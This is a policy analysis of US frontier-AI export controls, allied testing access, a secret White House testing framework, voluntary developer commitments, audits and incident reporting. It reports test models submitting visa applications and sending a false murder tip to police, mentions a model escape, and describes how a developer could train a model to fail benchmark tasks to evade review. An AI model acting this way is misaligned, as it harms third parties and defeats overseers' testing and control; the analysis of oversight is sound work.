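Within days of the June controls, some foreign governments came to doubt that they could rely on the United States, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* argues that the administration had "set fire to its own strategy" of getting the world to adopt American AI, and had strengthened foreign ambitions for "AI sovereignty", the ability to do without someone else's models. A commentary in War on the Rocks warns, as a group of senators did in August, that buyers may turn to Chinese models, which it describes as cheaper, nearly as good and increasingly easy to deploy.

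This argument works better for companies buying a model than for governments testing one. A British bank that loses Fable 5 can switch to a Chinese model by the following week. AISI can't test another model instead of Mythos 5.1, because it needs to know what Mythos 5.1 can do to British networks. Building a domestic rival would help both, but it would take years and a lot of money.

Allies have some bargaining power. They buy American models, employ many of the people who maintain widely used software, and can offer sites for data centres. Anthropic has been considering Australia as a second location for training its models, and Wroe wants more American AI infrastructure in trusted countries. A government that hosts data centres can reasonably ask for a say in who uses them, although an American developer would still have to obey American export law.

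### The diffusion rule's country tiers

The US government has tried to specify which countries it trusts. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which governed exports of advanced chips and the storage of powerful models' weights. The rule divided the world into three groups of countries (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the rule's three tiers of access to advanced chips. The 18 allies in Tier 1, including Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, could buy them almost freely. Most other countries were in Tier 2 and faced limits on the number of chips, which they could raise by meeting security standards or reaching an understanding with Washington. Countries in Tier 3, including China and Russia, could not get any advanced chips.

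The rule also controlled model weights, which US export law had never done before. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's AI order, but exempted open-weight models. Nobody could export covered weights to Tier 3. In Tier 2, only companies headquartered in a Tier 1 country could store them, and only in data centres that met strict standards for computer security, physical security, staff and suppliers. A British company could have kept Heron's weights in such a data centre in Singapore, but a Singaporean company generally could not.

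An ally could at least look up its tier and see what it had to do to get more access. But the tiers caused resentment. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier, which was awkward for a single market. Of the nine countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States, only four were in the top tier. The other five (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) were in Tier 2, so a negotiator who copied the old list today would be telling these new partners that the United States does not fully trust them.

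Seven Republican senators complained in April 2025 that the rule would push buyers towards cheap Chinese substitutes. The following month, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which was due to take effect on 15 May. Kessler, the export control chief, promised instead to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" and keep it from adversaries. Thirteen months later, his department's controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied equally to Britain and Russia.

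The diffusion rule would not have settled the dispute over AISI, because it dealt with where chips and model weights could be located and barely addressed who could test a model remotely or how early. Even a Tier 1 government had no right to demand a model from a developer.

### Four ways to arrange access

Negotiators could approve each foreign applicant separately, publish a new list of trusted countries, admit only government testing institutes, or agree to accept each other's test results.

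| Design | Leakage | Speed | Duplicated testing | Dependence on Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case approval | Low, if officials check applicants well | Slow and unpredictable | Likely | Very high |
| Country list | Moderate | Fast once the list exists | Likely | High whenever the list changes |
| Government institutes only | Low with remote testing | Fast for institutes, no help to firms | Some, partly useful | High without a guaranteed place |
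| Mutual recognition of tests | Lowest | Slow to set up, then fast | Little | Lower if each side accepts the other's results |

Case-by-case approval is roughly what Washington has now. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, Constantin (2026) described the administration in July as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, though the White House says that companies make these decisions. Individual checks can catch a risky applicant from a friendly country, but they take time. Agencies have up to 90 days to decide on an ordinary export licence, while Heron's preview lasts 30 days. A company that applied on the first day might get its answer two months after the public got the model. Officials could prevent this delay by automatically approving an application unless they object within, say, ten days.

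A country list is much quicker, because the British bank qualifies as soon as Britain does. Its weakness is that it takes no account of the individual company. The South Korean telecoms firm whose reported links to China worried American officials came from a country in the diffusion rule's top tier. A list could be a sensible way to decide which countries' citizens may work at an American developer without a licence, subject to screening, but it would be a poor way to decide who gets a hacking model with few safeguards.

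Limiting access to government institutes keeps the number of organisations with access small, but the risk of theft also depends on how many copies of the weights exist. If six allied governments each held Heron's weights, with a 1 per cent chance of theft at each during the review, the chance of at least one theft would be about 6 per cent (1 − 0.99⁶). If all six tested the developer's copy remotely, there would still be only one copy to steal. This design doesn't help the British bank, however, and its software suppliers also have to wait unless AISI passes on any flaws it happens to find.

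Some of the duplicated work would be useful. If CAISI sees a model fail at an attack in all ten attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. Ten more failures at AISI, on the same test, would lower that limit to about 14 per cent. Different tests might be even more useful, because a second team with its own software can notice a mistake that the first team would repeat.

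Mutual recognition means that one government accepts another's test results instead of repeating the work. American and European drug regulators already rely on each other's factory inspections in this way. This could save a lot of time. In the earlier example, comparing two checkpoints took one analyst 42 working days of reading, so five institutes doing it separately would need 210 working days. Sharing results would also mean that fewer people need access to the model, which lowers the risk of a leak.

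The main obstacle is the NSA's classified benchmark. Britain can't sensibly accept a score on a test it has never seen. The United States and Britain share a lot of secret intelligence, so Washington could show British evaluators the tasks. Sharing them with the whole EU would be much harder. CAISI's unclassified evaluations are an easier place to begin, and the American and British institutes have already jointly tested a model before its release.

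Britain is trying to supply common methods. In late November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says the institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. The Americans seem willing to discuss methods even with a rival. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he and Chinese officials would work on ways to share techniques for testing advanced systems. If the United States can discuss testing methods with China, secrecy is a weak reason not to discuss them with Britain.

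For Heron, the best arrangement would probably combine parts of these. UK AISI and one or two similar institutes would test the model remotely from 2 March, at the same time as CAISI, and divide the unclassified tests between them. The institutes could start by accepting each other's results on the simplest tests, then accept more as they gained confidence. Allied companies would join the preview on the same criteria as American ones, so a foreign firm that maintains important software would get in ahead of an American one that doesn't. Officials would have ten days to object. They would reserve slow individual approval for any ally that wanted its own copy of the weights.

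That still leaves allies exposed if the United States again forces the withdrawal of a model they rely on. It is unlikely to give up the power to act immediately in an emergency, but it could promise to call allied governments and explain the decision the same day. It could also let their network defenders keep using the model for a fixed period, unless those defenders were the reason for the withdrawal.

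## Should the terms and thresholds be public?

The White House has chosen not to publish the framework, so a British official who wanted such a promise could not check whether it already contains one, and neither could most American developers.

### The decision not to publish

On 3 August 2026 a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports the official's explanation that the administration did not have to "broadcast" things just because they were unclassified. That explains why officials thought they could withhold the text, but it doesn't identify any harm from publishing it. The White House has also argued that tests related to national security could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's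 *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. This is a good reason to withhold the tests, but it hardly applies to the date on which a review starts.

Companies went to Washington the next day. Fortune (2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies among those attending. A source told Nolan that only a handful were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Both accounts may be right, because the smaller companies may have come for a related event that the invitations mentioned but Semafor could not identify.

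Axios names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the companies that had commented on a draft, but Semafor's sources said they had not seen the details before the meeting. If all three had seen a draft but not the final terms, they could have influenced the framework without knowing which of their suggestions officials had accepted.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four agencies on 1 September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to produce key documents. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an account of the government's 30 October letter by the small outlet Bot Mutiny, reports that officials withheld all 60 pages they had found.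 The officials' index describes the framework as a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. Seven pages leave little room for detail on storage, staff, timing and partners, so officials and companies may be settling much of this case by case.

Officials wrote that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". The exemption they cited applies only to properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with what an official told Axios on 3 August. That official may have been mistaken, or the government may have classified the document later. If it was already classified on 4 August, the company staff who read it would have needed security clearances, and no account of the meeting mentions any. Officials also cited an exemption that protects internal deliberations, although they had called the document complete and shown it to outside companies.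 As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims, and no news outlet appears to have obtained the seven-page document.

### Five things officials could publish

The order itself requires much less secrecy. In the Federal Register text, "classified" describes only the benchmarking process and does not appear in the clause on the framework. Axios treats the threshold as classified too. That is the natural reading, but officials can run a classified process and still publish the resulting number.

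| | Status under the order | What secrecy protects | What secrecy costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework text | Not classified | Security arrangements during a review | Developers can't weigh the terms before deciding whether to take part |
| Threshold | Set by a classified process | Knowledge of what officials fear | Developers can't tell whether a model is covered |
| Test questions | Classified | The value of the test | Outside experts can't find mistakes |
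| Results | Shared with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Unpatched flaws and trade secrets | Congress and customers can't tell whether reviews work |
| Participants | No rule on secrecy | Customer lists, and partners whom thieves might target | Outsiders can't check for favouritism |

### Who needs to know the terms?

Developers that missed the briefing have to decide whether to join a process whose terms they can't read. Suppose the secure storage and access logs that the framework reportedly requires take four months to build. A company that read the terms on 4 August could have both ready in early December. Egret's developer, the smaller company in the earlier example, might learn of the requirements only when it asks for a determination in January, and would not be ready until May.

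An early look at the rules helps a company even if it dislikes them, but the advantage would be larger if the leading firms had also shaped the terms to suit themselves. They seem to have failed to do so on coverage. OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly lobbied for reviews to include competitors that trail them, but the definition that sources described to reporters covers only closed, state-of-the-art models.

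Twenty-eight organisations asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. The Center for Democracy and Technology and Americans for Responsible Innovation led the effort, which had support from both sides of politics, including Americans for Prosperity and Public Citizen, as Gold reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026). In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the signatories accept that officials may need to withhold some portions, but want to see the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argue that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could disadvantage smaller and open-source developers and lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading firms gain control of the rules meant for them.

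The harm to open-source developers depends on a review's commercial value. Nolan reports that companies working with open weights do not know whether they could submit a model. That may not matter much while a review brings only delay. But De Mooy suggests encouraging participation by letting companies advertise that a model has completed its review. Smaller developers would then have more reason to fear losing customers to government-approved models, especially if they couldn't find out how to qualify.

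Congress has a stronger claim than the public to see the framework, because its members can read classified documents. National security is therefore a poor reason to withhold it from them, yet Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Congress had not seen it by September. Lawmakers then had until 30 September to extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share information about software flaws. An official had said that the new clearinghouse for such flaws would be "fundamentally challenged" without an extension. The administration was asking Congress to support a programme without publishing its terms, and a month later it cited the same Act as a ground for withholding the framework.

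Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, adds that the order requires no unclassified summaries for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role. Allied governments have even less information. UK AISI can't sensibly rely on an American result without knowing roughly what the evaluators tested and on which version of the model. Protect Democracy notes that independent evaluators also don't know whether the federal review looks for escapes like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. These evaluators may repeat the government's work, or leave a gap because they assume officials have covered it.

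### What would publication give away?

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions, because developers could train on them. Suppose the benchmark has 200 tasks and a threshold of 60 per cent, and Heron can solve 65 per cent. If 40 representative tasks leak, a developer that wants to avoid review could train Heron to fail all of them. Its score would fall to 52 per cent, and Heron would escape coverage with its hacking ability otherwise intact. Training Heron to solve all 40 would instead raise its score to 72 per cent.

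Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group, objects that the public can't scrutinise the quality or relevance of the benchmarks. Officials could partly address this by publishing a few tasks after they stop using them. Outsiders could then judge whether the tasks were realistic and the marking was fair, without learning the current tasks.

A hostile government could learn from a published threshold roughly how much hacking ability worries American officials, and perhaps what their defences can't handle. Hickok, who is critical of the order, accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. But the risk depends on how precise the threshold is. Officials would reveal a good deal if they named a particular kind of network and the number of steps a model must complete without being noticed. Saying only that a covered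 model can find and exploit unknown flaws without help would reveal almost nothing, since Anthropic announced in April that Mythos could do so.

A full report on Heron might list unpatched flaws in real programs or record the wording that got past its filters. These details become less useful to attackers once developers fix the problems, so officials could publish a summary first and the details later. UK AISI's published results for GPT-6 Astra gave the share of simulated runs in which the model carried out an attack. That figure helps readers judge the risk but is of little use to attackers.

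American practice has moved away from publication. De Mooy writes that within days of the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its reports. Even the developer may struggle to use a classified result. Hickok notes that staff without security clearances might never learn how their own model scored. If evaluators found a weakness in Heron's safeguards on 20 March, the engineers repairing it would need an unclassified description that day.

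Publishing the names of trusted partners could help a thief choose whose account to attack. The government's index also gives a commercial reason for withholding them, which is that they come from confidential customer lists. Of the 30 withheld records, 28 are messages to developers identifying the partners cleared for early access, which suggests that officials did more than offer feedback on companies' choices. Neither security nor commercial confidentiality justifies hiding the selection criteria or the number of partners. Some partners may not mind being named, given that Anthropic announced eleven of them for Glasswing. The names of participating developers are even less sensitive, and Sam Altman has said publicly that OpenAI submitted Astra.

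A columnist at Semafor defends keeping the framework private, arguing that its real purpose is to give the government a head start in cyber attack and defence. Any government would want to hide what its agencies do with Heron during those weeks, but it could still publish the terms on which they get the model. For example, officials could delete a paragraph about where the NSA stores the weights and publish the rules on deadlines, extensions and appeals.

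### Encryption keys and chips

De Mooy cites US export rules as a precedent for dividing the material this way. For decades, she writes, the rules have included public limits for encryption and computing hardware, while the government has kept its assessment methods classified.

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret key, which an eavesdropper can try to find by testing every possible key. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possibilities. A computer testing a billion keys a second would take 18 minutes to try all 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible 40-bit keys, and about 2.3 years to try every 56-bit key. For common kinds of encryption, US export rules control products that use keys longer than 56 bits. An exporter can check its own design against that threshold without the NSA having to disclose how fast its computers are or whether it knows a quicker method than testing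 every key.

Such a limit does reveal some information. In the 1990s American companies could export software with 40-bit keys fairly freely, but stronger products faced closer scrutiny. From this limit, foreigners could guess that American agencies could break 40-bit encryption, but they could not tell how much stronger encryption the agencies could break.

Because the Commerce Department's limits on chip exports were public, Nvidia could design around them, but everyone could also see the gap that Commerce had to close. The October 2022 rule covered chips that met two conditions. The first was a score of at least 4,800, which any manufacturer could calculate by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, which performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, scored 312 × 16 = 4,992. The second condition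 was the ability to exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia made a version of the A100, called the A800, that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second and could still be sold to China. In October 2023 Commerce dropped the second condition, which brought the A800 under the controls.

### Is there a similar measure for AI?

Key length and chip speed work as public limits because a company can calculate them from its own design and they correspond fairly closely to what officials worry about. No measure of an AI model has both properties. A developer can estimate training compute in advance, but De Mooy calls it "a screen, not a definition of risk". A score on a public hacking test tracks the danger more closely, but the developer learns it only after training a model, and can train the model to change the score.

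De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review the model. Only a threshold based on something like compute or spending could let them do that, which is another reason to use one as a public screen before the classified test.

Officials could publish a description of the capability instead of a number. They might ask developers to come forward if a model has, without human help, found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in widely used software. Egret's developer could check that with its own tests, and the NSA could keep its tasks and passing score secret. The description would cover too many models once small models could do this too, so officials would have to update it. Commerce took a year to correct its chip rule, while the leading AI model typically stays in the lead for about seven weeks.

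## Do developers keep voluntary commitments, and who checks?

Publishing the framework would show outsiders what developers had agreed to do, but not whether they were doing it. AI companies have been making promises to governments since 2023, so there is now a record of whether they keep them.

### The 2023 commitments

Eight companies joined the original seven White House signatories in September 2023, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024). The September version of the commitments also corrected the narrow scope that CNAS had noticed. It applied to any model stronger than its developer's previous best, even if another company already had a stronger one.

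Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies on the eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders try to make its models misbehave, and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363, about 76 per cent. The whole team settled the rest. The average company met 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent.

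The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper's abstract gives the average for this commitment as 17 per cent, but its results section gives 22.9. The higher figure can't be right, because the commitment had three indicators and no company met more than two. The five companies that scored above zero could therefore have met at most 10 of a possible 48, or 21 per cent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two each. If the other two met one each, the total is 8 of 48, or 17 per cent.

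A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent but undisclosed security gets the same score as one with none. Only one of the eight commitments was to report anything publicly. Some of the full marks are also uninformative. Fourteen companies scored 100 per cent for marking AI-generated sound and images, many because they made no models that produce either.

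The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour, because it has no scores from before July 2023. Every company reported what its models could do, but it would have wanted to advertise that anyway. Wang and colleagues blame part of the uncertainty on the White House, which set up no way to monitor the commitments and wrote some of them so loosely that it is hard to tell what would count as keeping them. Under one, for example, companies commit "generally" to protecting children.

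### Seoul and early access

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments persuaded sixteen companies, later twenty, to promise more specific policies. By February 2025, each was to publish the limits beyond which it would consider a model's risks intolerable, and how it would stay within them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits. METR's comparison, cited earlier, covers twelve published policies, so quite a few signatories seem to have missed the deadline by a long way or never published.

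A company could have a policy and still face a dispute over whether it was keeping its commitments. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and publishing detailed safety information only weeks later. Google said it was honouring the commitments, which named nobody who could settle the dispute.

Developers at first did poorly at keeping their promises to give governments early access to models, but their record has improved. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, leading developers backed government testing of models before release. The following April, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the British institute anything close to pre-release access. At the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues credited two of the sixteen companies they assessed, OpenAI and Anthropic, with sharing non-public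 information with the US government, based on their testing memoranda. Google and Microsoft have since signed agreements with CAISI and would presumably qualify too.

These figures cover signed agreements, which are easier to find than completed tests. The clearest recent lapse, over Mythos 5.1, is hard to blame on Anthropic alone, since the White House had reportedly asked it to keep the model from British testers. A company that has promised early access to two governments can't keep both promises if one government objects to the other's access.

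### Anthropic rewrites its own promise

Companies can also change a commitment openly. In its first safety policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

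Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which might make the world less safe. It committed instead to publishing a roadmap of its safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks.

The reasoning is respectable, but a promise to pause matters most when competitors are close, because that is when a developer has the most to lose by pausing. Competitors are usually close. The lead typically lasts only about seven weeks, so few developers will ever have one long enough to train safely. Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed limits, danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed and which make no exception for a developer whose rivals are close behind.

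Anthropic remained cautious after dropping the pledge, as the training delay that Amodei disclosed in November showed. But without the pledge, nobody outside the company could have held it to a delay if its executives had decided against one. Officials who rely on a company's policy in a voluntary agreement should therefore ask for notice before the company weakens that policy, and for the right to reopen the agreement when it does.

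### What happened in the chemical industry

Economists have had longer to study voluntary codes in other industries. The US chemical industry's trade association adopted one, called Responsible Care, in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at an American-owned plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to manage pollution and safety better, but at first nobody outside the industry certified that they did, and members that ignored the code faced little risk of punishment.

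King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, improved more slowly than other chemical companies, based on the toxic emissions that plants must report to the US federal government. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to account for the possibility that companies with bad records may have been more likely to join. They estimated that joining raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 per cent relative to similar plants outside the programme.

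The same two researchers got the opposite result for accidents, estimating that the programme had cut them by more than two-thirds. One explanation is that companies keep the promises that serve them, and they have more reason to prevent explosions, which wreck their own plants, than fumes, which mostly harm the neighbours.

If AI developers behave the same way, they will guard their weights fairly well without much supervision, because a thief who copies Heron also takes its developer's business. This makes it more likely that the low scores for weight security partly reflect secrecy. Outside checks would help more with misuse and containment, where most of the harm falls on people outside the company. The comparison is loose, though, because a chemical plant's emissions are far easier to measure than a model's risks.

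### The accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence adds checks of this kind. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page accord on 29 September. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but no obligations under the accord.

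The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the accord's text. Each company commits to monitoring its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" checks it again. A committee of independent board members receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

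On 3 December members of the Super Intelligence Force met the signatories and set dates. The White House statement, as CNA (2026) quotes it, contains these milestones:

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor alignment and stop models reaching other systems in unexpected ways |
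| 31 January 2027 | Have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The statement's wording is weaker than some headlines suggest. It covers only internal standards, which each company could write for itself, while *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, could suggest a common industry standard. A company would also keep its commitment if it aimed to hold its board committee meeting in January but didn't.

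The dates are also in an odd order. The companies will hire auditors a month before the standards are due, and the board committees are supposed to review compliance by the due date. Few auditors will have finished any work by then. The January meetings can show whether each company has a team, an auditor and a document, but probably not whether its controls work.

### What can an auditor verify?

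An auditor can check procedures much more easily than it can check how a model will behave. Suppose Heron's developer claims that its staff monitor every internal run in which the model can use tools. The auditor picks 100 runs at random from the company's records and looks for evidence of monitoring. If staff had failed to monitor 2 per cent of the runs, the chance that the sample would include at least one of them is

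1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

That is a strong check for a few days' work. But it covers only runs that appear in the records, so the auditor would also have to compare the records with information the monitoring team doesn't control, such as the computer cluster's electricity use or billing data.

The same auditor could confirm who had access to the weights in February, whether engineers repaired the faults that testers reported, and whether the board saw the results. It could also hire specialists to attack the filters, but it couldn't certify that Heron will never break into another company's network, because no sample of past behaviour covers every situation the model will encounter.

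Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether controls "are operating as intended", so the company decides what the controls are meant to do. If the developer intended to log only a tenth of the runs, and did, the auditor could give it a clean report. Financial auditors avoid this problem because they check a company's accounts against published accounting rules. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not provide a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, although the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

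So each company will apparently choose its own auditor, and presumably pay it. The best evidence on the effects of this arrangement comes from Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed the system for some of these factories. Their auditors were randomly assigned and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. The remaining factories chose and paid their auditors as before. Auditors under the old system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above it. Under the new system, auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

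Assigning auditors at random would be hard in AI because few organisations have the necessary skills, and some of them already work for the developers. The other two changes are easier to copy. The signatories could pay into a common fund, and CAISI could repeat a few of each auditor's tests. Scott Kupor, one of the task force's leaders, has suggested something close to the second idea. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he describes auditors who report to company boards while officials can still verify compliance and pursue enforcement. He also says that existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility would help hold developers accountable.

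### Reporting incidents

Audits happen only occasionally, but a government that wants to limit the damage from an escaped model needs to hear about the escape immediately. In early October, Anthropic told officials about incidents it had discovered in late September. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that one of the company's test models had submitted 19 visa applications through the State Department's public website in August and another in May. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been hacked. An Anthropic model had also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

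The task force responded that companies must disclose such incidents immediately and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional", but it named no penalty and cited no law. Eight days later, according to MeriTalk, the task force's chairman, Jay Clayton, cited the visa case as a reason it was considering mandatory reporting. This suggests that the October demand had not yet created a legal duty. Emil Michael, who also helps lead the task force, is to build the system companies will use to submit their reports, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

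The visa case also shows that no such system can make a company report what it hasn't detected. The first application went in four months before Anthropic noticed. Most deadlines run from discovery, which gives developers a small reason not to look very hard. An auditor could help by checking whether the company searches its old records for incidents, and how far back.

### Duties backed by law

State law already makes some commitments legally binding. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, much like the ones the Seoul signatories promised, and then to comply with it. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The developer may still change its framework, even to promise less, but it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's revision of February 2026 would probably have been lawful under those rules.

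California lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits before they passed the law, though developers must disclose the extent to which they use outside evaluators. Lawmakers kept a requirement that developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Most of the listed incidents involve death, injury or a greater risk of catastrophe, so a less serious failure, such as a batch of unfinished visa forms, would probably not qualify. As written, the White House's October demand covers more incidents than California's law, but only the law carries a penalty.

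New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a stricter reporting deadline. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, and each repeated violation can carry a penalty of up to $3 million. Anthropic took at least eight days after discovering the visa applications to tell the State Department about them. Illinois also has a statute, SB 315, for models of similar size.

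The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in sales, the maximum fine is $600 million, which is more likely to influence executives than a $1 million penalty in California.

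Of the federal bills described earlier, Gottheimer and Lawler's would have the NSA do the checking, Cantwell's proposal would have independent auditors do it, and Anthropic's draft would leave it to a federal judge after a long process. None of them has become law.

Federal officials may still be able to enforce parts of the accord. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has often brought cases against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the task force. A developer that told customers an independent auditor had approved Heron, when no audit had taken place, would be taking a serious legal risk. The risk would be much smaller if it failed to do something it had only said it would "aim" to do.

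### A step towards law, or a substitute for it?

The 2023 commitments led to a temporary binding rule. The companies had said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Six months later, the Commerce Department used the Defense Production Act to start requiring some developers to report safety test results before release, according to Axios' *Biden administration is officially collecting safety information from some AI model operators* (2024). Industry groups objected that government review would slow innovation. The rule lost its basis when Trump revoked Biden's order a year later, but the voluntary commitments formally remained in place.

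California's law is a better example of legislation that grew out of voluntary commitments. Several companies had already published frameworks and worked under them when lawmakers wrote it, so the state could require an existing practice. The accord might help Congress in the same way. Its signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and Clayton has said the task force will consider what Congress could do, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.

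The administration's other statements suggest that the accord would be a substitute for regulation. El Cronista reports that Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI even though some industry leaders have asked for it. The White House has also proposed that Congress override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), a machine-written summary that no editor had reviewed. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, the accord would take the place of duties that already exist in California. In October, Senator Mark Warner complained in MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* that the administration had resisted meaningful safeguards "without offering a serious alternative". He did not know whether the new task force would develop safety standards or review advanced models.

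The accord would be more useful to legislators if they could see its results. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, saying what they did to meet it and what they would have done anyway. A report on the accord could name the auditor and describe the standard it used, the systems it examined and the faults it found, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. That report would be due on 29 March 2027, six months after the signing, but the task force has to make its recommendations to Trump in February. It will have little evidence by then except what the companies tell it.
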